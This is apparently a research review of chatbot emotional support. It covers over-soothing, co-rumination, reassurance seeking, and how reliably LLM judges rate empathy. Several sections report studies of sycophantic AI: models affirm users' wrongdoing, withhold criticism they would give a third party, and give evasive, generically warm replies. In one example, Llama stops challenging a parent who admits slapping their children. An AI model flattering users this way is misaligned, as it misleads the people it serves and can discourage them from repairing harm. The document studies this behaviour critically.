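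The evidence linking co-rumination to symptoms is correlational. In *Co‐Rumination as a Moderator Between Best‐Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress*, adolescents who co-ruminated more had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress (standardised coefficients of 0.17 to 0.19), while those with more support from a best friend had fewer (−0.12 to −0.20). The study controlled for earlier distress, but it measured co-rumination at the same time as the symptoms, so distressed teenagers may have co-ruminated more because they had more problems to discuss.

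The two associations can work in opposite directions within the same friendship. In *Online support seeking, co-rumination, and mental health in adolescent girls*, girls who turned to friends for support had fewer symptoms once the analysis accounted for co-rumination, but turning to friends also made co-rumination more likely. Co-rumination isn't always associated with worse outcomes, however. In *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, Van Zalk and Tillfors (2017) followed 526 adolescents and found that, among the more socially anxious, co-ruminating with online friends weakened the link between social anxiety and later depressive symptoms. Teenagers who find most conversations frightening may be better off having a gloomy conversation with a friend than not talking at all.

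Chi and colleagues use co-rumination as an analogue for chatbot replies that sound supportive while reinforcing the user's view of events. The analogy is reasonable, but co-rumination is a pattern across many exchanges, so no single sympathetic reply amounts to it. Specific, attentive replies can contribute to it, as can warm but shallow ones. A model that kept asking questions like "What exactly did she say?" could keep someone on the subject all evening. Even the understanding reply to the user whose manager presented their report could contribute, since it gives them a more interesting way to think about the hurt, while the next-step reply at least gives them something to do.

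### Reassurance seeking

In reassurance seeking, even accurate comfort can be harmful. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) drives home and begins to worry that they hit a cyclist. They ask their partner, who says they would certainly have noticed. The anxiety drops, and the relief rewards the asking, so the urge to ask is stronger the next time the doubt appears. The person also never discovers that the anxiety would have faded without an answer. No answer gives complete certainty, either. The person remembers that the radio was on, worries that they might not have heard a collision, and asks again.

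The standard cognitive-behavioural account of OCD treats repeatedly asking for reassurance as a compulsion, much like checking or washing. A similar pattern can occur in other kinds of anxiety, for example when someone keeps asking whether a symptom is serious. The usual treatment for OCD has the person face the doubt and resist the compulsion. Trials support the treatment as a whole, but they are only indirect evidence about reassurance because the treatment changes several things at once.

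Answering the first question is usually just helpful. The trouble comes with repetition, and a chatbot makes repetition easy, because it will still answer at three in the morning when a partner would have gone to sleep. By the tenth time, a better reply might be:

> You've asked me this several times tonight, and each answer has helped for a few minutes. That must be exhausting. Could you try leaving the question alone for half an hour and see what happens to the worry?

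This reply shows more understanding of the user than "You didn't hit anyone, I promise". But a judge needs the conversation history to compare the two properly. If it sees only the latest message, it could easily pick the promise because this reply would look evasive.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, list requests for reassurance as a sign that a user may be emotionally vulnerable. They argue that the same empathic words can console one user and entrap another, though their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens. They also warn against making chatbots colder, because a user whose distress comes from not being believed can be hurt again when the chatbot withholds recognition.

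### When comfort is the right reply

Plenty of research supports acknowledging a person's feelings. Communication researchers call a message person-centred when it recognises someone's feelings and helps them explain those feelings. People generally rate such messages as more helpful than messages that dismiss the feeling or tell them how they ought to feel. Much of this evidence consists of ratings, so the doubt that Nils and Rimé raise applies here too. But besides soothing, a good person-centred message addresses why the person feels as they do, which makes it closer to the understanding reply in this report's example than to the mirroring one.

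Unsolicited advice can also go wrong, because it can imply that the person has overlooked something obvious or ought to be coping better. Wang and Juan (2026), in *Expecting Empathy*, cite earlier findings that people rate advice more highly when it follows emotional acknowledgement. They also analysed 28,239 posts from Reddit communities on careers, business and personal finance, each with its top-ranked reply. Replies to posts that combined distress with a decision contained about as much empathy as replies to purely emotional posts (0.47 and 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 3), and they also gave more practical help (83% of the reply rather than 77%), so people did not give up one to provide the other. However, about 61% of the top replies to either kind of post contained no empathy at all, and other readers' votes don't show whether a reply helped the person who posted.

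People most want to talk soon after an upsetting event, but at that point they tend to stand by their first interpretation and aren't ready to reframe it, according to *Psychosocial consequences of sharing emotions*. Nils and Rimé suggest offering comfort first and reframing later, although their experiment didn't test that order. If anything, its results are evidence against waiting, because listeners reframed the film minutes after it ended and it worked. This was probably because the viewers had no personal stake in their first interpretation.

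People care whether an account of their troubles feels like their own. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience, then showed them a version that GPT-4o had reframed. Most felt less negative afterwards, but the new version also felt less authentic to them and less their own. Some scrutinised it as they would an outsider's advice.

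The best kind of support also depends on the problem. Optimal matching theory, which Wang and Juan draw on, holds that practical help suits stress whose source the person can control, while emotional support suits stress whose source they can't.

Combining this with Rimé's model gives a fairly clear idea of when soothing is enough. A woman whose husband died last week believes that he is gone and that she will miss him terribly. She is right, so there is nothing to reframe, and no plan will solve the problem. Sympathy gives her closeness and some relief from loneliness, and she needs both, even if the effect wears off by tomorrow. Soothing is also enough for someone who has done everything they can and is waiting for a test result, or who asks only for company. Someone too upset to take anything in may need soothing first and the rest in a later message.

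Soothing becomes over-soothing when the person also needs something that comfort can't provide. They may need to make a decision, learn an important fact, correct a mistaken belief that is causing most of their distress, or make amends while they still can to someone they have hurt. Many situations call for both comfort and practical help. A man whose father is dying can't change the diagnosis, but he may have to decide tonight whether to fly home, and a reply that only comforts him doesn't help him decide.

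A judge can look for some of these signs in the user's message, such as a deadline or a question. Others, such as how long ago the event happened or whether the user has already tried the obvious remedy, often aren't there. When they're missing, a reply that offers some comfort and asks one good question is probably safer than one that guesses.

### Soothing and reframing by AI

Few studies compare how people respond when an AI soothes them with how they respond when it reframes their problem. The closest is *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 389 adults in China, most of them students, each read about an everyday setback, such as a failed presentation or an unanswered message. Each scenario came with a negative thought, for example that the other person "may be rejecting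 me". Participants rated how believable the thought was and how bad they felt, both before and after reading one reply.

The AI model DeepSeek drafted the replies, and the researchers edited them into four styles. One gave neutral information, one was empathetic, one asked Socratic questions about the evidence for the negative thought, and one offered empathy followed by the questions. The empathetic reply reduced bad feeling more than the Socratic one did, but the Socratic reply led people to write better alternatives to the thought. The three styles other than neutral information all reduced belief in the thought more than neutral information did, and empathy followed by questions reduced it most.

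That is roughly what Rimé's distinction predicts, and it supports acknowledging the feeling before questioning the thought. But the troubles were imaginary, and the researchers measured everything within minutes. An alternative thought scored high only if it separated facts from inferences and included another explanation, which the Socratic reply had just told people to do. Believing a negative thought less is also good only if the thought is wrong, and sometimes a friend who hasn't answered really is rejecting you.

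Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, followed people with real troubles for longer. They randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup either to a session of about 20 minutes with a chatbot called overit or to questionnaires alone. The chatbot asks about the breakup, looks for a belief such as "I'm not good enough", questions the evidence for it and explores other explanations. Among the 171 people who completed the survey a week later, breakup distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the control group. After about a month, the gap had narrowed, with reductions of 9.8 and 7.3, mostly because the control group had continued to improve.

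A chatbot can challenge people's beliefs and still leave them feeling better a week later. Users also rated it highly for empathy and support, although some found its directness uncomfortable. The trial doesn't show that reframing caused the improvement, because the control group had no chatbot. Twenty minutes of sympathetic conversation might have helped just as much, and Menzel and colleagues say a supportive chatbot would be a better comparison.

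One participant concluded from the session that they had wrongly blamed themselves for the relationship, when in fact "I was failed by someone I trusted". That may be true, and it could be a great relief to someone who blames themselves unfairly. But the chatbot had heard only one side of the story, and a conversation designed to reframe a user's belief can also lead them to a new conclusion about who was at fault.

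Some evidence also supports plain venting. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research, describes a study of young adults in which venting with an AI reduced negative feelings more when people were fairly worked up. The survey leaves open whether such benefits come from validation or from the coping advice that chatbots often add.

### When the AI takes the user's side

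In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied replies that affirm what the user did. Affirming an action is closer to endorsing it than to soothing the user, because a reply can comfort someone without approving of how they behaved.

Researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants read about one of four disputes from a Reddit forum and imagined themselves as the person the forum's members had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 participants each described a real conflict from their past and discussed it with an affirming or disapproving chatbot for eight turns.

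In all three experiments, people who received affirmation felt more "in the right" and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. On a seven-point scale, willingness to repair was 1.45 and 1.03 points lower in the two experiments with imagined disputes and 0.49 points (about 10%) lower in the live chats, the most realistic test. Participants also rated affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the first experiment and the live chats, they trusted the affirming model more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

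In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also made some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or on their willingness to repair the relationship. A judge that learned to penalise warm language would therefore miss the cause of the harm and fail to penalise endorsements written in a neutral tone.

Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones, so part of the gap may come from disapproving replies making people more apologetic. They acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

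Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with an affirming chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who measured different outcomes, but it suggests that one affirming conversation may do less harm than the comparison with disapproval implies.

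The main experiment assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in twelve sessions over three weeks. People with the affirming chatbot felt better after conversations and felt more understood, and the feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot kept no memory between sessions. But their emotional well-being was no better than that of the other chatbot groups. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with others.

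In another experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. They were more likely than people who chose the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. All three chatbots ran on the same model with the same instructions on tone, so the affirming one was no better able to understand people.

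Agreement may not be the whole explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues used a second model call to remove validating language as well as affirmation from the neutral chatbot's replies, so its users may also have gone without ordinary acknowledgement of their feelings. Either way, people can feel understood even when the chatbot doesn't understand them any better.

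## Do current models comfort too much, and can readers tell?

In the experiments on affirming chatbots, researchers instructed the chatbots to take the user's side. The results show how agreement affects people, but not how often an ordinary chatbot agrees with its users or how much it comforts them. Chi and colleagues collected thousands of replies from a model given little or no instruction and measured how much each one soothed, reframed or endorsed. They then tested whether experts, LLM judges and ordinary readers could see the differences.

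### Nine behaviours in three groups

Their framework lists nine things a reply to a distressed person might do. The examples in this table are invented replies to the user whose manager presented their report.

| Factor | Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Emotional validation | "It makes sense that this hurts." |
| Soothe | Regulatory containment (calming the person down) | "You don't have to settle this tonight." |
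| Soothe | Esteem support | "You put real care into that report." |
| Reframe | Cognitive reappraisal | "She may have been presenting for the whole team." |
| Reframe | Psychoeducation | "People tend to replay a slight that is still unresolved." |
| Reframe | Moral discordance | "Presenting a team member's report isn't stealing." |
| Endorse | Appraisal endorsement | "She did it to get the credit." |
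| Endorse | Moral concordance | "That was wrong of her." |
| Endorse | Emotional amplification | "You should be furious." |

For each behaviour, an LLM judge first answers a yes-or-no question, called a gate, about whether the reply contains it. If it does, the judge rates its strength from 1 to 4. Chi and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for scores that rise and fall together. This produced the three groups in the table.

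Endorse is almost unrelated to the other two factors, but Soothe and Reframe have a moderate positive correlation (0.31). In these replies, more comfort tended to come with somewhat more reframing, which does not fit well with the simplest account of over-soothing, in which comfort replaces other kinds of help.

Part of the overlap may come from moral discordance, which covers any verdict that contradicts the user's own. "You didn't do anything wrong here" counts if the user blames themselves, although it's as much a comfort as a correction. In the factor analysis, moral discordance loaded 0.49 on Reframe and 0.35 on Soothe, so it belongs partly to both. A model could therefore raise its Reframe score by reassuring people who feel guilty, without telling anyone something unwelcome.

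The Soothe score alone can't show whether a reply over-soothes. It partly measures cognitive empathy, because to earn a 4 for emotional validation, a reply has to identify a feeling or fear that the user hasn't named but that is driving the distress. The judge also scores the strongest instance anywhere in the reply, so one comforting sentence before three paragraphs of practical help can score as high as a reply that only comforts.

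### The same model as a friend and as a therapist

Chi and colleagues took 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from venting forums and half from advice forums. GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post three times, once with no persona, once as "a close friend" and once as "a licensed therapist". Luna is the cheapest version of GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), so larger models might behave differently. Two LLM judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, both produced usable ratings for 8,930 of the replies.

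Each of the three Soothe behaviours appeared in 80 to 93% of replies, compared with 68 to 85% for each Reframe behaviour and 19 to 40% for each Endorse behaviour.

These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because a behaviour can pass the gate when it is barely present. To pass the gate for emotional validation, a reply only has to refer to the user's emotional state, so "You're probably overreacting a bit" passes and gets a strength of 1. In a sample answer in the instructions for appraisal endorsement, a reply passes with "so it felt deliberate", which only restates the user's own interpretation. The strength ratings are a better guide, and Chi and colleagues used them to compare the personas. This table gives each persona's average shift from the replies with no persona, in standard deviations (SD).

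| Persona | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Both personas made the replies more soothing, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. The shifts in Endorse and Reframe are small. An increase of 0.2 SD would move a typical reply from the 50th percentile to roughly the 58th. Appraisal endorsement appeared 13 percentage points more often in the friend's replies than in the therapist's, and moral concordance 7 points more often. Emotional amplification, present in about 19% of replies, didn't reliably differ between the personas, but the friend was readier to state other people's motives as fact.

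Reply length explains some of this. After adjustment for length, the therapist was no longer reliably more soothing than the friend, and the gap in Reframe shrank to 0.17 SD. The gap in Endorse grew to 0.43 SD, so length doesn't explain the friend's tendency to take sides.

An earlier comparison with GPT-5.3 and different persona prompts also found more endorsement from the friend and less from the therapist. The friend's effect on comforting behaviour was about three times as large in that comparison, but Chi and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the older prompts, which described the two roles in less parallel ways. A developer who writes a warmer description of a "friend" may get a much larger shift than the one in the table.

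Endorsement is sometimes justified. If a landlord has kept a tenant's deposit for no reason, "That was unfair" is accurate and the tenant may need to hear it. Chi and colleagues accept this and describe the problem as calibration, meaning whether the reply treats an uncertain interpretation as settled. Their scores don't measure that, because the posts give only one side and the judges couldn't check what happened.

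### What experts, LLM judges and lay raters noticed

To check the LLM judges, two clinically trained annotators independently rated 60 of the replies without knowing which persona had written them. Chi and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

| Comparison | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
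|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max with the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| One LLM judge with the other | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Lay average with the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Both LLM judges agreed substantially with the experts' average on all three factors. On Endorse, they seem to agree with that average more than the experts agree with each other. This doesn't make them better judges than the experts, because averaging two people's scores cancels some of their individual quirks and makes the average easier to match than either person's scores.

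The experts' agreement of 0.40 on endorsement is the more worrying figure. With only 60 replies, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so their agreement could be fairly good or little better than chance. The LLM judges agreed with each other more than either did with the experts, which may mean that they apply the rubric more consistently or that they miss the same things.

The lay raters were 94 adults in the United States. Each read one post and its three replies in random order, without being told that an AI had written the replies. They answered a plain-language version of the nine questions, then rated how helpful and how desirable each reply was. Individual raters hardly agreed about endorsement, with a reliability of 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.29 for Soothe and 0.27 for Reframe.

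Chi and colleagues then took the 30 cases in which both experts had marked an endorsing behaviour as present. A majority of lay raters spotted the behaviour in only 18 of them (60%), although they were explicitly looking for it. These were presumably the clearer cases, since both experts had to agree.

However, endorsement may not be uniquely hard to see. The lay raters caught 67% of the reframing on which both experts agreed, which is hardly better than their rate for endorsement. With only 30 cases, the true rate for endorsement could be from 42% to 75%. The lay raters caught 86% of the soothing, but they also reported soothing in 41% of the cases where both experts had found none. Readers seem quick to see comfort in a reply, whether or not trained annotators would agree.

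On a scale from 0 to 4, the average helpfulness rating was 2.73 with no persona, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. The friend and therapist were equivalent by the standard Chi and colleagues had registered in advance, a difference of less than half a point. Desirability ratings didn't differ significantly (2.77, 2.93 and 2.67, in the same order). Readers could tell the personas apart to some extent, identifying the right one 48% of the time when guessing would have given 33%.

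Preference ratings don't show that the friend style tells users what other people were thinking and who was in the wrong more often than the therapist style does. Suppose a developer choosing between the two as a chatbot's default asks ordinary people to rate both, and the friend scores 2.87 and the therapist 2.78. The developer would reasonably conclude that the choice hardly matters, and might pick the friend because it's slightly ahead. Collecting more ratings wouldn't reveal the difference, and the same is true of pairwise verdicts.

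The evidence for the blind spot is limited in three ways, though. The personas compared differ only modestly in endorsement, and readers might well react to the larger difference between replies that endorse a lot and replies that don't endorse at all. Readers also scored each reply on a scale, and a forced choice can bring out a preference that doesn't show up in ratings. When Ibrahim and colleagues made people choose one of three chatbots, a small majority picked the affirming one. Finally, the raters were reading about a stranger's troubles. The person who wrote the post might have been more pleased by the endorsement, or quicker to notice that the reply had got the story wrong.

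### Replies to people who seem upset

GPT-5.6's replies to venting posts scored 0.58 SD higher on Soothe than its replies to requests for advice. A considerate friend would also comfort people more when they vent, but the replies to venting scored 0.31 SD higher on Endorse too, and most of that difference remained after adjusting for topic, length, negative feeling and conflict. In a larger collection of posts by the same people, Chi and colleagues found much more all-or-nothing language when they vented than when they asked for advice. The model therefore agreed more in the kind of post where people describe things in more absolute terms.

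Venting posts differ from requests for advice in many ways, so it's hard to tell which difference affected the model's reply. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) kept the post the same and changed only the information the model had about the user's mood.

The study used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each of seven models first evaluated "the narrator's actions", as if the story were about a third person, and then received the same post as a message from the user. In one example, a juror recognises the defendant as someone who used to be a jerk to people at college, keeps quiet about it and pushes the jury to convict. The model called this highly unethical when judging the narrator, but when replying to the juror it noted more mildly that jurors are supposed to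 be impartial. Its reply was even less critical when it also learned that the juror had been feeling sad.

When a model had judged a post's narrator to be in the wrong, it withheld that judgment from the user between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the time. Shifts towards harsher judgments of the user were much rarer.

This first result is weaker evidence of too much comforting than it seems. The models were explicitly asked to evaluate the narrator, but when the post came from the user, they received only the post. An assistant may reasonably say less when nobody has asked for a verdict, although people who post on that forum usually want one. The labels were also binary, so a reply that didn't mention fault counted the same as one that told the user they had done nothing wrong.

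The test of mood doesn't have this problem, because both versions were replies to the user. The only addition was a line in the system prompt, the model's background instructions, describing how the user had been feeling. On average across the models, loneliness raised the rate of withheld criticism by 12.9 percentage points and distress by 10.3. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increases ranged from 17 to 25 points. The system prompt barely changed Claude's rate, but the rate rose by 16 points when the user had said in an earlier message that they felt distressed.

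Mentioning joy also raised the average rate, by 7.8 points. If the models were holding back only to protect vulnerable people, joy should have had little effect. More than half of the effect of loneliness may come from mentioning any emotion at all.

Li and colleagues repeated the test with 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions. The models rarely switched from disagreement to agreement. More often they stopped taking a position, which Li and colleagues call "evasive sycophancy". A model might pick out the least controversial part of the post, restate the user's opinion in other words, or shift to discussing how the user must be feeling. The most extreme case was GPT-4o, whose rate of moving from disagreement to no position rose by 63 points when the user had been feeling angry, though that figure is based on only about 38 posts.

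The replies that took no position also got the highest scores for emotional reaction from a classifier trained on the EPITOME framework, but on a separate measure, the emotions they expressed matched the user's least. Li and colleagues suggest that such replies may be emotionally generic. This comes close to a direct observation of over-soothing, since the replies are warmer but fit the user's feelings less well and don't address what the user wrote. Endorse would miss much of this, because a reply that takes no position doesn't agree with anyone.

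### What the model stops doing

Li and colleagues looked at single replies, but people usually reveal their troubles gradually. Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026), in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, split 472 Reddit posts into short fragments and sent them to a model one at a time, turning each post into a conversation. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, produced more than 6,200 replies in total. Another LLM labelled each reply with up to three kinds of support, such as advice, validation or teaching (giving facts or explaining skills).

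The researchers also estimated the level of user distress represented in the model's internal activity. They applied linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to that activity and sorted each turn into no distress, mild distress, or moderate distress and above.

Llama and OLMo both explained less as their estimates of the user's distress rose, but neither simply replaced help with comfort. Llama explained things in 35.8% of its replies when it estimated no distress and in 8.3% when it estimated moderate distress or above, while its rate of validation rose from 28.4% to 59.4%. OLMo explained less overall, and its rate fell by 6.8 points, while its rate of validation stayed at around 60 to 67%. Advice held steady in Llama and fell by 11.8 points in OLMo. Both models also expressed more empathy and referred users to outside help more often as their estimates rose.

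The decline in teaching is the best-supported result, because human annotators agreed with the labels for teaching reasonably well. In OLMo, however, the decline was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for similarity between replies in the same conversation. The limit of three labels per reply could also have exaggerated the decline, since a reply labelled as validating, empathising and advising could not also be labelled as teaching. The user's message might explain some of it too, because a calm question about when babies start to crawl calls for facts more than a message like "I can't do this any more" does.

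The rise in validation is weaker evidence. Two human annotators barely agreed on what counted as validation (kappa = 0.16), and the codebook defines it as explicit agreement with the user's views or conduct. One of its examples ends with "you're doing the right thing!", which is endorsement as this report uses the term, so the label mixes accepting someone's feelings with approving of their decisions. The system prompt also instructed both models to validate the user's feelings and offer gentle encouragement, so some validation was expected. But the instruction was the same at every level of distress, so it can't by itself explain why Llama's rate doubled.

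The models' estimates of distress were also often wrong. For posts that human raters had judged to contain no distress, the probes matched that rating on only 17.6% of turns and indicated mild distress on 55.4%. If a model mistakes a calm message for a distressed one and comforts more as a result, some people will be soothed when they gave no sign of needing it.

In one conversation, a 16-year-old whose girlfriend is pregnant writes in the fourth message that he has no idea what to buy or where to find parenting courses. Llama replies with a list of tips that starts with staying calm and focused, and ends the reply with "you're going to be an amazing dad!" The annotating model found advice, encouragement and a compliment in the reply, but no teaching or referral. When Llama received his whole post at once, it suggested parenting courses.

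In a more serious case, a parent admits to having slapped their children. Llama first answers that this is physical abuse and never okay. When the parent then writes that they have mostly kept it under control, Llama praises their courage, self-awareness and self-control. It still gives advice and points to outside help, but it no longer challenges the parent, even though the children are no safer than they were one message earlier. Star and colleagues chose these conversations as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens, but a test that uses only first replies, as Chi and colleagues' does, could miss it.

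### A template that people like

Soothing can also be habitual. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* identifies ten tactics that people and models use to express empathy, including validation, paraphrasing, advice and questions. In the first of its two studies, three models and 27 people with a background in psychology answered 101 Reddit posts, and human coders marked every tactic. The second study compared three newer models' answers to 1,000 posts with each post's top-voted comment of at least 100 words.

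In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, most of the models' replies followed the same template. They opened by restating what the user said and validating their feelings, sometimes after an "I'm so sorry". They then gave advice and information, tied to the user's situation with more paraphrasing, and occasionally returned to validation or encouragement. This template matched 83 to 90% of the models' replies in the first study and 60 to 83% in the second, compared with 40% of the replies by people with psychology training and 6.4% of the Reddit comments.

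In the second study, at least 95% of each model's replies contained paraphrasing and 89 to 96% contained validation. The taxonomy counts paraphrasing as perspective taking, since restating someone's situation is supposed to show that you understood it. But the definition is mainly about repeating people's feelings back to them, so much of it could be mirroring. A judge that took paraphrasing as evidence of cognitive empathy would credit nearly every reply with cognitive empathy.

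The template also leaves room for practical help. In the first study, 89 to 99% of the models' replies gave advice, as did 55 to 81% in the second. But only 1 to 11% of each model's replies in the first study contained a question meant to understand the person better. A reply that validates the user, restates the problem and then offers six numbered tips isn't obviously over-soothing, but it may still solve the wrong problem because the model never found out what the user needed help with.

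The missing questions matter less if the model asks them later in the conversation. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, examined 322 real conversations in which people sought emotional support from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. The models asked questions in 25 to 34% of their turns, compared with 42% for human supporters in a separate set of conversations. When the models used a tactic in one turn, they also used it in the next 50 to 56% of the time, compared with 27% for the humans. These models are several generations old, and they weren't answering the same people as the human supporters, so the size of the gap may not hold today.

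Readers like the models' replies, even though all this makes them sound mechanical. In the first template study, 500 people rated replies without knowing who had written them. The three models averaged 4.14 to 4.20 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for the human writers. The models also scored higher for appropriateness. The study presents the template as a reason for these ratings, but it didn't compare ratings of replies with and without the template, so something else, such as the models' fluency, could be responsible. The prompt had also asked the models for "an appropriate and empathic response", so they might display less empathy when replying to a user's ordinary message.

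### How much is too much?

In this research, the appropriateness ratings come closest to a direct answer, and they suggest that readers don't find the comfort excessive. They can't settle the question, because each rater read only four to eight replies, all addressed to strangers, and a formula that seems considerate the first few times may become irritating by the twentieth. Readers who fail to notice endorsement when they're looking for it may also fail to notice what a soothing reply leaves out.

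Counting over-soothing properly would require a standard for what each user needed, and these studies mostly lack one. Chi and colleagues told their judges not to consider whether a reply suited the situation. That was sensible for measuring behaviour, but it means "It makes sense that you're devastated" scores the same for a widow as for someone with an hour left to appeal an eviction. Star and colleagues can identify a need in individual conversations, as when the boy asks where to find parenting courses, but their labels record only what the model offered.

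Li and colleagues come closest, because they compare a model's reply to the user with its own judgment of the same events. But that judgment is an unreliable standard. Claude's judgments put the narrator at fault in 94% of the posts and Qwen's in only 58%, so at least one of the models was wrong about many narrators. When a model whose judgments are that harsh gives the user a more lenient reply, the reply may sometimes be closer to the truth.

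## How closely do LLM judges agree with experts and with users about empathy?

To evaluate an LLM judge, a developer has to compare its verdicts with those of trained experts, lay readers, or the person who was in the conversation, and these people may prefer different replies. In the example of the user whose manager presented their report, an expert might choose the understanding reply because it follows what communication research recommends. A lay reader might find the mirroring reply kindest, and the user, who is furious, might choose the one that says the manager stole the work. A judge that agreed with any one of them would then disagree with the other two.

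### Agreement with experts

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, Nature Machine Intelligence, 2026) compared three LLMs with experts and lay raters on 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets. Each dataset had its own questions about the supportive replies, 21 in all. The three experts, two senior communication professors and a junior scholar, were members of the research team. The experts gave 3,150 ratings, the LLMs gave 3,150, and the lay raters gave 2,844.

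The main results use Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its median agreement with the experts was 0.60 (weighted kappa), about the same as the experts' agreement with each other (0.58) and well above the lay raters' agreement with the experts (0.33).

As in Chi and colleagues' study, comparing the LLM with the experts' combined score gave it a slight advantage, but that may not be the whole explanation. In *PsychAgent* (2026), which tests an AI counsellor, an LLM rater agreed with each of two human raters (0.77 and 0.88) more than they agreed with each other (0.68). However, about 80% of the ratings were 4s and 5s, so the study had few poor replies to test the raters on.

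This table gives the median agreement between pairs of experts, then Gemini's and the lay raters' agreement with the experts' median score.

| What the raters assessed | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Lay raters with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Understanding** | | | |
| Communicates understanding of experiences and feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Uses paraphrasing to demonstrate understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
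| Shows understanding of the person's feelings | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| **Emotional expression** | | | |
| Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Validates emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Would make the person feel validated | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Would make the person feel cared for | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
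| Provides emotional support | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| **Other behaviour** | | | |
| Explores experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encourages elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Gives unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Dismisses emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Experts agreed with each other most about things a reader can point to, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed almost as well about understanding (0.29 to 0.60) as about emotional expression (0.39 to 0.65). Gemini's agreement with the experts was 0.60 to 0.75 on emotional expression but only 0.35 to 0.59 on understanding. In the study's supplementary results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a similar gap, but Gemini's two ranges mostly overlapped. Each figure comes from only 50 conversations, so the gap may not be real.

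Kumar and colleagues report that the LLM reached their threshold for high agreement, 0.58, on every component where the experts reached it. In their table, however, Gemini narrowly missed the threshold on one such component, whether the reply would make the person feel understood. This is one of the most important questions for detecting over-soothing.

The bigger problem is that high agreement on these questions wouldn't prove that a judge can recognise understanding. A reply that mirrors the user's feelings can also paraphrase what they said, and people can feel understood by a chatbot that merely takes their side, as they did in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments. In one dataset, experts also answered nine overlapping questions, including how understood, validated and cared for the person would feel. For eight of the nine, the experts' answers to the other questions predicted more than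 90% of the variation in their scores (a variance inflation factor above 10). They may have been recording the same overall impression on several questions. If so, a judge could match their "understood" scores just by noticing which replies seemed nice.

Gemini's weakest result was on whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions. The supplementary results were no better, with kappa between 0.05 and 0.14 for every model and prompt. Dismissive replies may have been rare, which can lower kappa, but the experts reached 0.49 on the same conversations. In one conversation, the supporter answered, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. A judge that often misses such dismissals could reward a reply that sounds sympathetic but brushes the problem aside.

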